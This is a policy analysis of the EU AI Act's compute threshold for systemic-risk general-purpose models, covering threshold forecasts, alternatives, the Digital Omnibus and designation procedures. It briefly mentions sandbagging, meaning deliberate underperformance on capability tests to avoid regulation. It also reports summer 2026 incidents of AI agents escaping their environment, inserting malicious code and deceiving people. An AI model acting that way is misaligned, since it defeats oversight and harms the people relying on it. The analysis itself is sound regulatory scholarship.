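Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those at least equal to the capabilities of "the most advanced general-purpose AI models", and the European Commission's Recital 111 page repeats the definition. The definition compares a model with other models and doesn't refer to a particular amount of danger. The Commission's questions and answers also link systemic risk to the most advanced models "at any given point in time". On the natural reading of the text, a model that was among the best in 2023 can therefore lose its high-impact capabilities by 2026 without becoming any less able, which is an odd result for a safety law.

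The Act's definition makes it clearer which way the threshold should move than where it should be set. The Act doesn't specify how close to the best a model has to be, so "the most advanced" models could mean the top three or the top thirty.

Article 3(65) defines systemic risk separately, and that definition does refer to harm. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that a model must satisfy both definitions to belong in the upper tier. Recital 111 suggests otherwise, since it treats a model with high-impact capabilities as presenting systemic risk. Even if the stricter reading is right, it gives little support for a lower threshold, because it would exempt some harmless leading models from the upper tier without adding dangerous weaker ones.

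Article 51(3) requires the thresholds to "reflect the state of the art" as developments such as algorithmic improvements and increased hardware efficiency occur. More efficient hardware is a reason to raise the threshold, because more companies can afford to cross it. Algorithmic improvements are a reason to lower it if the aim is to track a fixed capability. They could also justify lowering it if the aim is to track the frontier, but only if models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP matched the best current ones. To build such a model, a developer would need to use training compute about fifty times as efficiently as xAI did with Grok 4. Distillation and long reasoning make this more plausible, but the Commission would need evidence that such models exist, not just evidence that algorithms are improving in general.

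### How many models are above the threshold

Epoch AI listed 33 publicly known models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as of mid-2025. To find them, its researchers checked models with top benchmark scores, popular downloads, and recent releases from companies with enough chips to train at that scale. Where developers had published the model's size and amount of training data, or the chips they used, Epoch calculated the compute directly. For many other language models, it estimated compute from benchmark results, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when tested on models with known compute. Only nine of the 33 models have what Epoch calls high-precision estimates. Epoch could not rule out that another 22 models also exceeded the threshold.

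CSIS's count from May 2026 is lower, at about 18. Since a released model's training compute doesn't shrink, CSIS presumably used a narrower selection of Epoch's data. The AI Office should have a better count than either, because providers have to notify it.

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast the numbers through 2028. They first project the world's total compute for AI, which grows 4.1-fold a year in their median case. That rate is a weighted average of a detailed forecast of 3.4 and a historical rate of 6.3, and they admit that the weights are subjective. They then assign 40% of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They divide this training compute among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023.

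In those years, each tenfold size range of models received about ten times as much total compute as the range below it, so each range contained roughly the same number of models. As the largest run grows, more of these ranges are above a fixed threshold, and the number of new models the threshold covers rises every year. A threshold set at a tenth of the largest run always covers only the top range. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that such a threshold would cover 14 to 16 models every year.

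Epoch AI's forecast instead projected the largest training run from investment, chip prices and training time, then sampled models from the historical spread of sizes below it. In its conservative scenario, investment levels off. In its aggressive scenario, investment in the largest computing cluster reaches about $1 trillion by 2030.

| Count or forecast | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
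| Known in April 2025 (Kumar and Manning) | About 30 | 2 |
| Known in May 2026 (CSIS) | About 18 | 3 |
| Forecast for the start of 2027 (Epoch AI) | Not given | About 30 (scenarios: 10 to 80) |
| Forecast for the end of 2028 (Kumar and Manning) | 165 (90% interval: 103 to 306) | 81 (90% interval: 45 to 148) |
| Forecast for the start of 2030 (Epoch AI) | Not given | 235 (scenarios: 61 to 528) |

The two forecasts broadly agree, but they are not independent, since both use Epoch's database of notable models. That database misses many smaller models, so the true numbers above 10^25 are likely to be higher. But the Act doesn't apply to models that companies release only outside the EU, and it may not cover some image and video generators. Erben and colleagues also forecast the number of models above 10^25 for dates up to August 2026, and their confidence intervals range from 25 to 2,007 models.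 The exact figures are therefore unreliable. The forecast of growth is much more reliable, because the count rises quickly in every scenario.

### The case for 10^26

Erben and colleagues recommend 10^26 FLOP because they think the threshold should cover only the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They argue that a 10^25 threshold covers previous generations that probably pose no systemic risk and gives the regulator's experts too many models to oversee. Targeting the most advanced models fits Article 3(64) well. A 10^26 threshold would also match the figure in the three American state laws, so companies wouldn't have to track two different thresholds.

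Some companies want the same thing. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, asked for a threshold of 10^26 before the duties began to apply in August 2025. It said that 10^25 risked covering less capable models than legislators had intended. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one.

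The main problem with raising the threshold to 10^26 is that it would soon be out of date again. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a tenfold increase offsets only about 17 months of growth. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that 81 models will exceed 10^26 by the end of 2028, several times the number Erben and colleagues want the regulator to examine. Erben and colleagues recognise this problem and propose reviews twice a year, each allowing for compute to roughly double over the following six months. Without regular reviews, raising the threshold would be a much weaker reform.

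A higher threshold would also depend more on figures that outsiders can't check. In Epoch's 2025 list, only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 have estimates above 10^26, and Epoch calls the Claude Opus 4 estimate speculative. It gives no figure for OpenAI's o3 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both models from France's Mistral on the list are between 10^25 and 10^26, so a threshold of 10^26 would have removed the presumption from the EU's best-known developer. That may help explain the higher threshold's appeal to some governments, but it isn't evidence about the state of the art.

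### Reasons to keep 10^25, or go lower

The best argument for keeping the threshold at 10^25 is that covering too many models is easier to correct than covering too few. The provider bears the burden of proof for a model above the threshold, while the Commission bears it for one below, and the provider usually knows far more about the model. A stable threshold also helps companies plan.

The compliance burden may grow more slowly than the number of models. Only twelve companies made the 33 models on Epoch's list, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of them. A company that already has evaluation staff and an incident-reporting system for one model should spend less on compliance for the next. But the AI Office still has to examine each model, so the savings are greater for providers than for the regulator.

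Dangerous abilities also spread quickly from the best models to others. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the best openly released model was six to seven months behind the leading closed models in cyber capabilities. If the threshold rose with the frontier, models could leave the upper tier while their abilities were still a threat. Erben and colleagues reply that society adapts, since people fix weaknesses and use newer AI for defence. That may be true of many risks, but the speed of adaptation is a guess, and a regulator would want to see society adapt before relaxing the rules.

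Anyone who cares mainly about a fixed level of danger should want a lower threshold. Some proposals for international agreements follow this logic. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight of them. The strictest would regulate training runs from 10^22 FLOP and prohibit those above 10^24. Two others would regulate from 10^25 and prohibit training only above 10^27. These proposals would cap the compute anyone may use to train a model, which is a different aim from supervising the leading companies.

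Lowering the EU threshold would bring in many more models. By May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models above 10^23 FLOP, the level at which the lower tier starts. Offsetting three years of algorithmic progress at the middle rate would mean lowering the threshold to 3.7 × 10^23, close to that level. Most general-purpose models would then carry the heaviest duties, and the regulator would spend much of its time on old and harmless ones. Erben and colleagues therefore treat lowering the threshold as a last resort and would rather have the Commission designate smaller dangerous models individually.

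That seems the better arrangement. A rising threshold would keep pace with the leading models, and individual designation would cover cases like ESM3. This only works if the Commission designates models; otherwise, raising the threshold just reduces coverage.

Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, criticises the Act for sorting general-purpose models into just two groups, those with systemic risk and those without, instead of matching duties to the level of risk. A middle tier with lighter duties would be a sensible answer, but the Commission can't create one by delegated act. Adding a second threshold would not solve the problem, because it would lead to the same four duties.

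### Replacing compute

Capability tests are attractive because the Act's definition is about capability. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), another external study for the JRC, sets out a method. The assessor first tests a model on individual benchmarks and stops if it scores badly. Otherwise, the assessor combines its scores on several benchmarks, covering subjects such as science, mathematics and programming, into a single number. The weights come from principal component analysis, a statistical technique that finds the combination of scores along which models differ most. It works here because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. The assessor then compares the result with that of a reference model, and a model that reaches the reference level counts as having high-impact capabilities.

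Hobbhahn and colleagues demonstrate the method on more than thirty models, using OpenAI's GPT-4o as the reference. They leave the choice of reference for actual use to the regulator, who would have to decide, as with the compute threshold, whether the test should stay fixed or follow the frontier. Keeping GPT-4o would fix the capability level, so more models would pass every year, while repeatedly replacing it with a newer model would make the test follow the frontier. Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend updating the benchmarks, thresholds and models every six months, so the test would need at least as much maintenance as a FLOP figure.

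Such a test would catch efficient and distilled models that a compute count misses, but nobody can run it before training, so it would not give the early warning that a compute count does. Developers might also make a model do badly on purpose, a practice called sandbagging, to avoid the heavier duties. General benchmarks may miss a specialised danger. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) rejects evaluations as the primary threshold because they cannot cover every risk an advanced system might pose.

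The industry paper considers capability evaluation the best metric in principle, but accepts compute for now because benchmarks lack common standards and soon become too easy. It proposes capability tests as an optional alternative, but providers given that choice would pick whichever measure kept their model out of the upper tier. Letting either measure place a model in that tier would be safer, and the Commission could probably arrange this under Article 51(3).

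Regulators could also use a model's number of users as a criterion. Some harms, such as those from a model's biases, become serious when many people rely on the model, and the Joint Research Centre's *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* proposes a way to measure this reach. But a regulator can count users only after release, so reach makes more sense as an extra reason for designation, which is how Annex XIII treats it.

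Legislators could also set the threshold by company instead of by model, as the American state laws do in part with their $500 million revenue test. Revenue appears in audited accounts, and a revenue threshold doesn't need adjusting when algorithms improve. It covers a large company's small, distilled and long-reasoning models along with its biggest one, and it spares start-ups. But a company with little revenue can still build a dangerous model, especially as costs fall. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that 10^25 FLOP of training costs about $7 million, which a company far below the American revenue threshold could easily afford.

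They also consider using training cost as the threshold, but find little advantage in it. Companies would disagree about whether to include salaries and failed experiments, and the regulator would have to correct for cheaper chips as well as better algorithms. Epoch AI estimates that chip performance per dollar has improved by 49% a year since 2023, so a threshold set at a fixed cost would allow more compute every year.

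Using revenue would at least avoid that problem, but the Commission probably couldn't introduce it under Article 51(3), so Parliament and the Council would have to change the law. The benchmarks and indicators in that article are meant to assess what a model can do, while revenue is a fact about its developer.

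## What has been changed since 2024: the threshold power and the Digital Omnibus

As of 5 December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have proposed or adopted a delegated act under any of its four powers over general-purpose AI models, although legislators meant this procedure to be quick. The threshold is still the 10^25 FLOP that negotiators agreed in 2023. Meanwhile, Parliament and the Council used the legislative procedure, which usually takes far longer, to pass the Digital Omnibus on AI less than eight months after the Commission proposed it. The Omnibus makes more than thirty amendments to the Act.

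### No delegated act so far

Article 51 still contains the 10^25 figure and the European Commission's power to change it, both worded as they were in 2024. The Commission's online edition of the Act, which shows the law as it stood on 27 July 2026, marks passages that the Omnibus added or amended, and Article 51 has no such marks.

An edition like this includes only changes already in force, so it would omit an act that the Commission adopted in September 2026 if Parliament and the Council were still examining it in early December. But the Commission could hardly have kept such an act quiet, because expert meetings and public comment normally come first. The AI Office also had an obvious occasion to mention one on 16 November, when it briefed the Act's Advisory Forum, a body of commercial and non-commercial representatives. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) lists the topics as enforcement,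 innovation work, two other EU initiatives and recent technological developments. The last topic covered capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research. The Commission would need material of that kind to reassess the threshold, but Uuk doesn't mention a plan to do so.

There is less evidence on the other three powers. In February 2026 the Commission listed systemic-risk criteria and energy reporting among the items it was setting aside, so it had evidently not adopted an act on either by then. The criteria correspond to its power to amend Annex XIII, and energy reporting probably corresponds to its power to set calculation methods under Article 53(5). There is no sign that it has started to revise the documentation lists in Annexes XI and XII.

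Leaving these three powers unused is easier to defend. Providers have had to produce the documentation only since August 2025, and using these powers is optional, unlike using the threshold power.

### How the threshold review stalled

On 30 July 2025, three days before the duties for model providers began to apply, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany were pushing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, also supported revising the threshold, and wanted to add a rebuttal mechanism, a way for a provider to show that its model does not belong in the upper tier. The Act already lets providers argue this, so the experts presumably wanted something clearer or quicker.

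The Commission intended to brief member states on its plans on 18 September, at a meeting of the AI Board, where national representatives advise on how to apply the Act. But there are no meetings on the Commission's list of Board meetings between 30 June and 24 October 2025, so the briefing may have moved to October or to a less formal setting, or may not have happened. According to Bertuzzi, the Commission also preferred to keep the threshold separate from its broader plans to simplify EU digital rules, which led to the Digital Omnibus on AI four months later.

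In early October the Joint Research Centre (JRC) published six external studies on general-purpose AI. They covered training compute and high-impact capabilities, a model's reach, safety benchmarks, how to categorise models and how to account for changes in a model's behaviour, according to MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025). The JRC (2025) expected the findings to inform regulatory work under the Act. In one of the studies, Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold to 10^26 and gave a technical argument for that figure, but the Commission had not endorsed either.

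An internal Commission note of February 2026 set out priorities for secondary legislation, meaning the delegated and implementing acts that fill out a law. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) summarises MLex's report on the note. The top priority was an implementing act on the procedure for enforcing the general-purpose AI rules, including fines and companies' procedural safeguards. Other priorities included a review of the compute threshold and regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test AI systems under supervision. The Commission "de-prioritised" systemic-risk criteria, energy reporting and codes of practice, but LexisNexis says it was unclear whether this ruled out adopting them in 2026.

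A review is also a weaker commitment than an amendment, because the Commission could review the threshold and decide to keep it. The choice of what to delay is a little awkward, because a higher threshold would make individual designation more important, and the Commission was postponing work on the criteria for it. The existing criteria in Annex XIII are usable as they stand, so the postponement is a concern only if the Commission thinks they need work.

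In April 2026 Bertuzzi reported that the Commission still had not committed to an update, although tens of models were likely to pass the threshold in the coming months. By then it was probably too late to change the threshold before enforcement began on 2 August. The procedure takes roughly five to eight months, so the Commission needed to publish a draft by about the beginning of March, or by early December 2025 if Parliament or the Council used the longer objection period. The Commission had enough time for either version at the time of the October studies, and just enough for the shorter one when it drew up its February note.

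The Commission's powers to fine model providers therefore took effect while the old threshold was still in place. By the autumn, public debate had moved to other problems. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, pointed to cases that summer in which AI agents had escaped their environment, inserted malicious code and deceived people. She said the EU would keep enforcing its rules (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). In November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, and civil-society groups were urging EU leaders to support full enforcement.

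### Why the Commission may have waited

The AI Office is short of staff by many accounts, but there is little evidence that this delayed changes to the threshold. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) described Brussels as the world's top AI regulator from 2 August. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), published a few days earlier, put the Commission's evaluation unit at 36 people. Uuk's October newsletter also reports criticism of the pace and resourcing of enforcement. Legislators evidently saw a problem, because they used the Omnibus to add a requirement to the Act that the AI Office have adequate resources. The requirement is subject to the normal budget procedure, so it doesn't guarantee any money.

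The Omnibus also gave the AI Office more work. The Office now has exclusive responsibility for many AI systems built on a model from the same developer or corporate group, and it supervises AI systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. The Commission needs procedural rules for this work, and by November 2026 it had produced a draft, to which the Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) responds. Officials who draft secondary legislation were clearly busy, but changing one number in Article 51 takes much less drafting than a set of enforcement procedures, and outside experts had already done much of the technical work. The size of the evaluation unit is also a poor guide to how many lawyers the Commission could have assigned to changing the threshold.

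Legal certainty is a plausible reason for the delay in the spring of 2026. Bertuzzi's April report presents the threshold as a test of how adaptable rules can also be predictable. A company hiring evaluators to prepare for August would not have wanted the rules to change in June. But this argument is much stronger against lowering the threshold than against raising it, because a higher threshold would relieve companies of duties. The need for certainty before August 2026 also cannot explain why there is still no draft in December.

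There is not much evidence of disagreement over whether to raise or lower the threshold. In 2025, after the release of DeepSeek-R1, a Commission spokesperson gave reasons for moving it either way. But France, Germany, industry, and Erben and colleagues all wanted it raised, and it is hard to identify anyone with similar influence who wanted it lowered. A dispute over whether to act at all seems more likely. Raising the threshold after the incidents of summer 2026 would have looked like deregulation at a bad moment, even though the largest models would have stayed in the upper tier. That might explain the Commission's caution in the autumn, but not in the year before.

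The lack of a deadline probably mattered more than any of these. LexisNexis points out that the Commission can decide when to adopt secondary legislation if the law sets no date for it. The procedural rules at the top of the February list had to be ready for the start of enforcement in August. The threshold review had no deadline, so the Commission could postpone it without breaking any obvious rule. This is an inference from the order in which the Commission acted, but it fits well with a shortage of staff, since a busy office tends to put off work with no due date.

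### How the Omnibus passed in under eight months

Parliament and the Council had to adopt the Omnibus before 2 August 2026, when the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those that companies use to select job applicants, were due to start applying. Otherwise, the duties would have applied without the technical standards that were supposed to tell companies how to comply, which were not ready. The Commission had asked the European standards bodies for the standards in May 2023. The bodies missed the original deadline of April 2025 and then an extended one of August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026.

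The Commission published its proposal on 19 November 2025 (Osborne Clarke, *Changes made in the AI Act proposed by European Commission*, 2026). The Council agreed its negotiating position on 13 March 2026 (European Commission, 2026). According to the law's preamble, Parliament adopted its position on 16 June, the Council approved the text on 29 June, and the two institutions signed it on 8 July. They set it to enter into force on the third day after publication instead of the usual twentieth. It did so on 27 July, six days before the high-risk duties would have started.

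Governments worked to keep the law narrow enough to meet this date. On 18 February the Council's presidency asked them to comment on its second compromise text by 26 February, and 21 did so. Denmark wrote in the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) that a targeted extension of deadlines should remain the main objective. Finland opposed additions that could delay adoption, such as new prohibited practices. Belgium supported the aim of one such addition, a ban on non-consensual AI-made intimate images, but did not want it to delay the law. Legislators included the ban and still finished in time.

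It is unclear whether any government or member of Parliament formally proposed changing the 10^25 figure during these negotiations. The governments' general remarks at the start of the Council document are mostly about deadlines and the proposed ban, and none mentions the threshold. Germany, which had wanted a higher threshold in 2025, called its remarks preliminary and referred to a position paper of 23 October 2025 and written comments of 16 January 2026, where it may have proposed a change. Any such proposal failed. The amendments that the European Parliament and Council adopted go straight from Article 50 to Article 56, so the classification rules and all the duties of model providers stay the same.

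### What the Omnibus changed

The table lists the changes that matter most for how the Act can be kept up to date.

| Subject | Before the Omnibus | After the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk duties for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring | Apply from 2 August 2026 | Apply from 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products | Apply from 2 August 2027 | Apply from 2 August 2028 |
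| AI in machinery | The Act's high-risk requirements apply directly | The Commission writes matching requirements into machinery law |
| Overlap between the Act and product laws | No general power to limit duplicate requirements | The Commission must adopt delegated acts by 2 August 2027 |
| Types of AI system that testing bodies may assess | No list in the Act | A list in Annex XIV, which the Commission can amend by delegated act |
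| Codes of practice for general-purpose AI | The Commission can approve a code by implementing act | The Commission publishes an assessment of the code |
| Systemic-risk presumption | 10^25 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |

Only Parliament and the Council could postpone the high-risk duties, because the dates are in the Act and the Commission has no power to move them. The Commission had proposed that the duties start some months after it decided that standards and other support were ready, with fixed dates only as a final limit. Denmark and Ireland wanted definite dates, which Ireland considered essential for legal certainty, and the final law has them. Definite dates make the timetable more predictable but harder to correct. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published only the standard on quality management and were still developing the rest. If too few are ready by December 2027, only another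 law can postpone the duties.

Legislators moved the EU's Machinery Regulation from Section A of Annex I to Section B. Most of the Act does not apply directly to products covered by Section B laws. The Commission must instead use delegated acts to add corresponding AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Later updates will also go through that regulation, which has a shorter objection period.

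The new Article 2(13) deals with similar overlaps in the product laws that stay in Section A. If a product law already requires, for example, the same risk management as the AI Act, the Commission can limit the Act's version of that requirement for that product, as long as people remain at least as well protected. Its delegated act has to specify which AI systems benefit, which requirements it limits and under what conditions. In effect, the Commission can now stop parts of the Act from applying to some products, which is a much more consequential power than revising a documentation list. But this power covers only high-risk systems in regulated products, so it doesn't benefit providers of general-purpose models.

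Under both Article 2(13) and the threshold power in Article 51(3), the Commission "shall adopt" delegated acts, but only Article 2(13) sets a deadline. If the Commission has adopted nothing by 2 August 2027, a member state could sue, much as Sweden did when the Commission missed a deadline on hormone-disrupting chemicals. Legislators drafted the Article 2(13) deadline while the threshold review was making no visible progress, but they did not add one to Article 51(3).

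The other new power, in Article 30(2), is more routine. Independent testing bodies check some high-risk AI systems before companies can sell them. Annex XIV now contains codes for the types of system and underlying technology that each body is competent to assess. The Commission can add, withdraw or reclassify codes "in light of technical progress, advances in knowledge or new scientific evidence". If developers start using a new kind of AI technology, the Commission can add a code for it without needing a new law from Parliament and the Council.

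The change to Article 56(6) is the only one in the table that directly affects general-purpose models. The Act used to let the Commission approve a voluntary code of practice by implementing act and give it general validity across the EU. Legislators removed this power because codes have limited legal effect and do not give companies a presumption of conformity, so following a code does not by itself count as compliance. The Commission now assesses whether a code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55, taking the AI Board's opinion into account, and publishes the result. It had already handled the existing Code of Practice in much this way in August 2025, when it and the Board confirmed that the Code was adequate. The amendment makes a revised code slightly easier to bring into use.

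Some of the Omnibus's other amendments changed what companies must do. For example, the Act originally required companies to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of "AI literacy", or understanding of AI, but they now only have to take measures to support it. The Commission could not have weakened this duty by delegated act.

### Comparing the two routes

The Omnibus took about as long as a delegated act on the threshold would take if Parliament or the Council extended the objection period.

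| Procedure | From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Omnibus | Proposal, 19 November 2025 | Signature, 8 July 2026 | 7 months and 19 days |
| Digital Omnibus | Proposal, 19 November 2025 | Entry into force, 27 July 2026 | 8 months and 8 days |
| Threshold change by delegated act (estimate) | Published draft | Binding law | 5 to 8 months |
| Average EU law, 2019–2024 | Proposal | Signature | 20 months |
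| Threshold review | Report of a planned briefing, 30 July 2025 | No known draft by 5 December 2026 | 16 months so far |

The first four rows exclude the time spent preparing a proposal or draft, while the last row covers only that time. The Commission may have spent much or little of it on serious analysis. The delay arose before Parliament and the Council had anything to object to, so a shorter objection period, like the one for machinery, would not have shortened it.

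The Omnibus shows that the EU can amend the AI Act in eight months, but it is only one case, and conditions were unusually favourable. Everyone involved knew the deadline, and the consequences of missing it were obvious. The core of the law also gave companies more time, which is easier to agree on than a new burden. A law to lower the compute threshold or require outside evaluation of models would have none of these advantages. It would more likely take about the average of 20 months, or longer if governments were divided.

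The Omnibus is also not evidence that ordinary legislation is faster than a delegated act, because no delegated act on general-purpose AI has been completed. If the Commission had published a draft delegated act on 19 November 2025, the same day as the Omnibus, the new threshold would probably have become binding between late April and late July 2026. In the worst case, the delegated act would have finished at about the same time as the Omnibus.

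Another drawback of using legislation to update one number is that Parliament and the Council can change other parts of a law once they have opened it, as they did when they added the ban on intimate images to a proposal that was mainly about deadlines. They cannot do this with a delegated act. The Commission therefore had a good reason to keep the threshold out of the Omnibus, but this also meant that the August deadline, which forced everyone else to decide, put no pressure on the threshold review. If the Commission published a draft now, in early December 2026, the new threshold would probably become binding between May and August 2027.

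## Adjusting coverage and duties without amending the Act

The Commission can change how the AI Act works without changing Article 51 or the annexes. It can move a single model into or out of the upper tier, publish its interpretation of the terms that determine who has duties, and encourage companies to revise the Code of Practice. Its 2025 guidelines settled several large questions within three months of the first public draft. It seems not to have used its powers over single models.

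| Device | What starts it | Legal force | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designating a model | The Commission's own initiative, or an alert from the scientific panel | Binding on the provider | None |
| Rebuttal | Arguments that a provider sends with its notification | The Commission's decision is binding | None accepted |
| Reassessment | A provider's request, at least six months after designation | The Commission's decision is binding | None |
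| Guidelines | The Commission sees a need | Not binding, but the basis for enforcement | Issued in July 2025, no known revision |
| Code of Practice | The Commission considers an update at least every two years | Voluntary | Published in July 2025, no known revision |
| Common rules in place of a code | A code is late or inadequate | Binding on all providers | None |

### Bringing in a model below the threshold

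Although the 10^25 FLOP threshold only creates a presumption, in practice it mostly determines which tier a model falls into. The European Commission does not expect providers of models below the threshold to notify it or to follow the upper-tier duties unless it has designated the model as upper-tier. A small model with frontier capabilities therefore stays in the lower tier until the Commission designates it.

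The Commission can designate such a model only if it concludes, using the criteria in Annex XIII, that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the leading models. A model's autonomy and ability to use tools can be decisive, which matters for models behind AI agents. The upper-tier duties begin when the Commission informs the provider of its decision, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission has been able to make these decisions since 2 August 2025, a year before it could fine providers.

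If a provider fails to notify the Commission of a model above the threshold, the Commission can also designate the model and fine the provider. The duties apply from the moment the model met the condition for the upper tier.

The harder problem is finding the small models, since their providers don't have to announce them. The scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office, can help. Under Article 90 (reproduced at ai-act-law.eu), the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the upper tier. An alert needs a simple majority of the panel, or 31 votes if all 60 seats are filled, and must include the facts and reasons behind it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). Members who want more evidence can ask the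 Commission to request it from the provider if a third of the panel agrees, but the AI Office can refuse.

The AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to act on an alert from the expert panel, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*. If the Office acts, the Commission informs the AI Board and can then demand information, evaluate the model or require the provider to take measures. The Commission can also designate the model as posing systemic risk, which the panel cannot do itself.

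The Commission originally wanted to use alerts much earlier. *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported in July 2025 that the Commission would rely on the panel's alerts to monitor models during the year before its full investigative powers took effect. But the Commission did not appoint the panel until 1 June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026), so there was no panel to send alerts for the first ten months of that period.

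### Letting a model out

A provider whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that the model should not be in the upper tier. Article 52(2) requires "sufficiently substantiated arguments" and treats success as exceptional. The most promising argument is that the model is less capable than the most advanced models. In its guidelines, the European Commission asks for actual or forecast benchmark results and strongly advises providers to add details such as the model's size, architecture, training data and expected tool use. It then considers whether the evidence "manifestly" calls into question the presumption that the model belongs in the upper tier.

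A provider can't use its safety measures to argue that a model poses no systemic risk. If a model could help somebody attack a power grid, for example, but its provider has trained it to refuse, the Commission still considers the risk present and treats the refusals as part of managing it. A provider that concedes its model is among the most advanced therefore has little room to argue that it poses no systemic risk.

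The provider must comply with the upper-tier duties while the Commission decides, and Article 52 sets no deadline for the decision. Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision and hear its response. If the Commission accepts them, the duties end on the day it informs the provider, but the provider must notify the Commission again if the relevant facts change substantially. The Commission can then reverse its decision. It can also designate the model later under Annex XIII.

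Under the guidelines, a provider seeking rebuttal has to show that its model falls short of a level of capability that the Commission expects to change over time, not "a fixed level of capabilities". The Commission has therefore adopted the reading under which the upper tier follows the frontier. This makes rebuttal a partial substitute for raising the threshold. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP has a twenty-fifth of the estimated compute of Grok 4, and its provider could have a good case if its benchmark results are also well behind. The Commission says it will consider how far a model exceeds the threshold.

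But rebuttal is a slow way to correct an outdated threshold. Each case needs evidence, an assessment and a reasoned decision, and the number of models above the threshold is rising quickly. The Commission could avoid many of these cases by raising the threshold once.

Rebuttal also works badly as models age. A provider presents its arguments with its notification, sometimes before training has finished, and the Commission compares the model with the most advanced ones at that time. A model that was near the frontier in 2025 may be far behind it by 2027. Article 52(5) lets providers request reassessment only if the Commission designated their model under Annex XIII. It doesn't mention models that entered the upper tier by exceeding the threshold, which are probably the large majority.

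The European Commission has partly filled this gap in its published answers to companies. It says it may consider information that a provider submits after notification, and that its decision on a rebuttal may set conditions for a future reassessment. Both steps are discretionary, so a provider with an ageing model still has no clear right to one.

Providers of designated models have a clearer procedure. They can request reassessment from six months after the Commission designates a model, giving "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the designation. If the Commission reassesses the model and maintains the designation, the provider must wait six months from that decision before requesting reassessment again.

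### No known designations, and no list

The Commission's public statements up to August 2026 give no sign that it had designated a model or accepted a rebuttal, or that the panel, which had only recently held its first meeting, had issued an alert. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (European Commission, 2026) describes the start of enforcement in some detail but mentions none of these. There is less evidence for the months after August 2026, and a successful rebuttal could easily go unnoticed because Article 52 doesn't require the Commission to publish its decision.

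Article 52(6) of the Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets, but sets no deadline. No such list appears to exist. This is harder to explain than the lack of designations, because providers have had to notify the Commission of models above the threshold since August 2025. Publication would tell companies and researchers which models carry the heavier duties. It would also help outsiders spot rebuttals, because a model that Epoch AI confidently puts above 10^25 FLOP but that is missing from the list might have left the upper tier through a rebuttal.

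The AI Office's preference for informal work may explain some of this. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* (2026) describes technical compliance dialogues, in which the Office's staff discuss risk management with a provider, as the Office's "first tool of choice". The Office intended to intensify these dialogues after August 2026 and to use formal powers only where dialogue was not enough. Dialogue can improve a provider's practices faster than a contested decision, but it can't move a model below the threshold into the upper tier, because the provider has no upper-tier duties until the Commission designates the model.

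Raising the threshold would make the Commission depend more on designation, a procedure that it has apparently never tried.

### Interpreting the Act through guidelines

The Commission's July 2025 guidelines affected far more companies than any single designation could. The AI Office opened a consultation on 22 April 2025, and the Commission substantially changed several rules before approving the final text on 18 July.

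The Commission raised the compute threshold for the lower tier before issuing its final guidelines. The EU AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* proposed presuming that a model that can generate text or images is a general-purpose model if its training compute exceeds 10^22 FLOP. The final guidelines use 10^23. The Commission explained that the models below 10^23 among its original examples were unrepresentative because academic groups and non-profits had trained them only for research. Neither figure is a strict limit. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech is not a general-purpose model, and a model below the threshold can be one if it is unusually versatile.

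The guidelines also set out what counts towards the 10^25 threshold.

| Compute used for | Counts towards 10^25 FLOP? |
|---|---|
| Training the model, including later fine-tuning by its provider | Yes |
| Generating artificial training data that is not public, including discarded samples | Yes |
| Training other models whose weights the provider merges into the new one | Yes |
| Generating artificial training data that anyone can access | No |
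| Training the larger model from which the provider distils a smaller one | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as those that score outputs during training | No |
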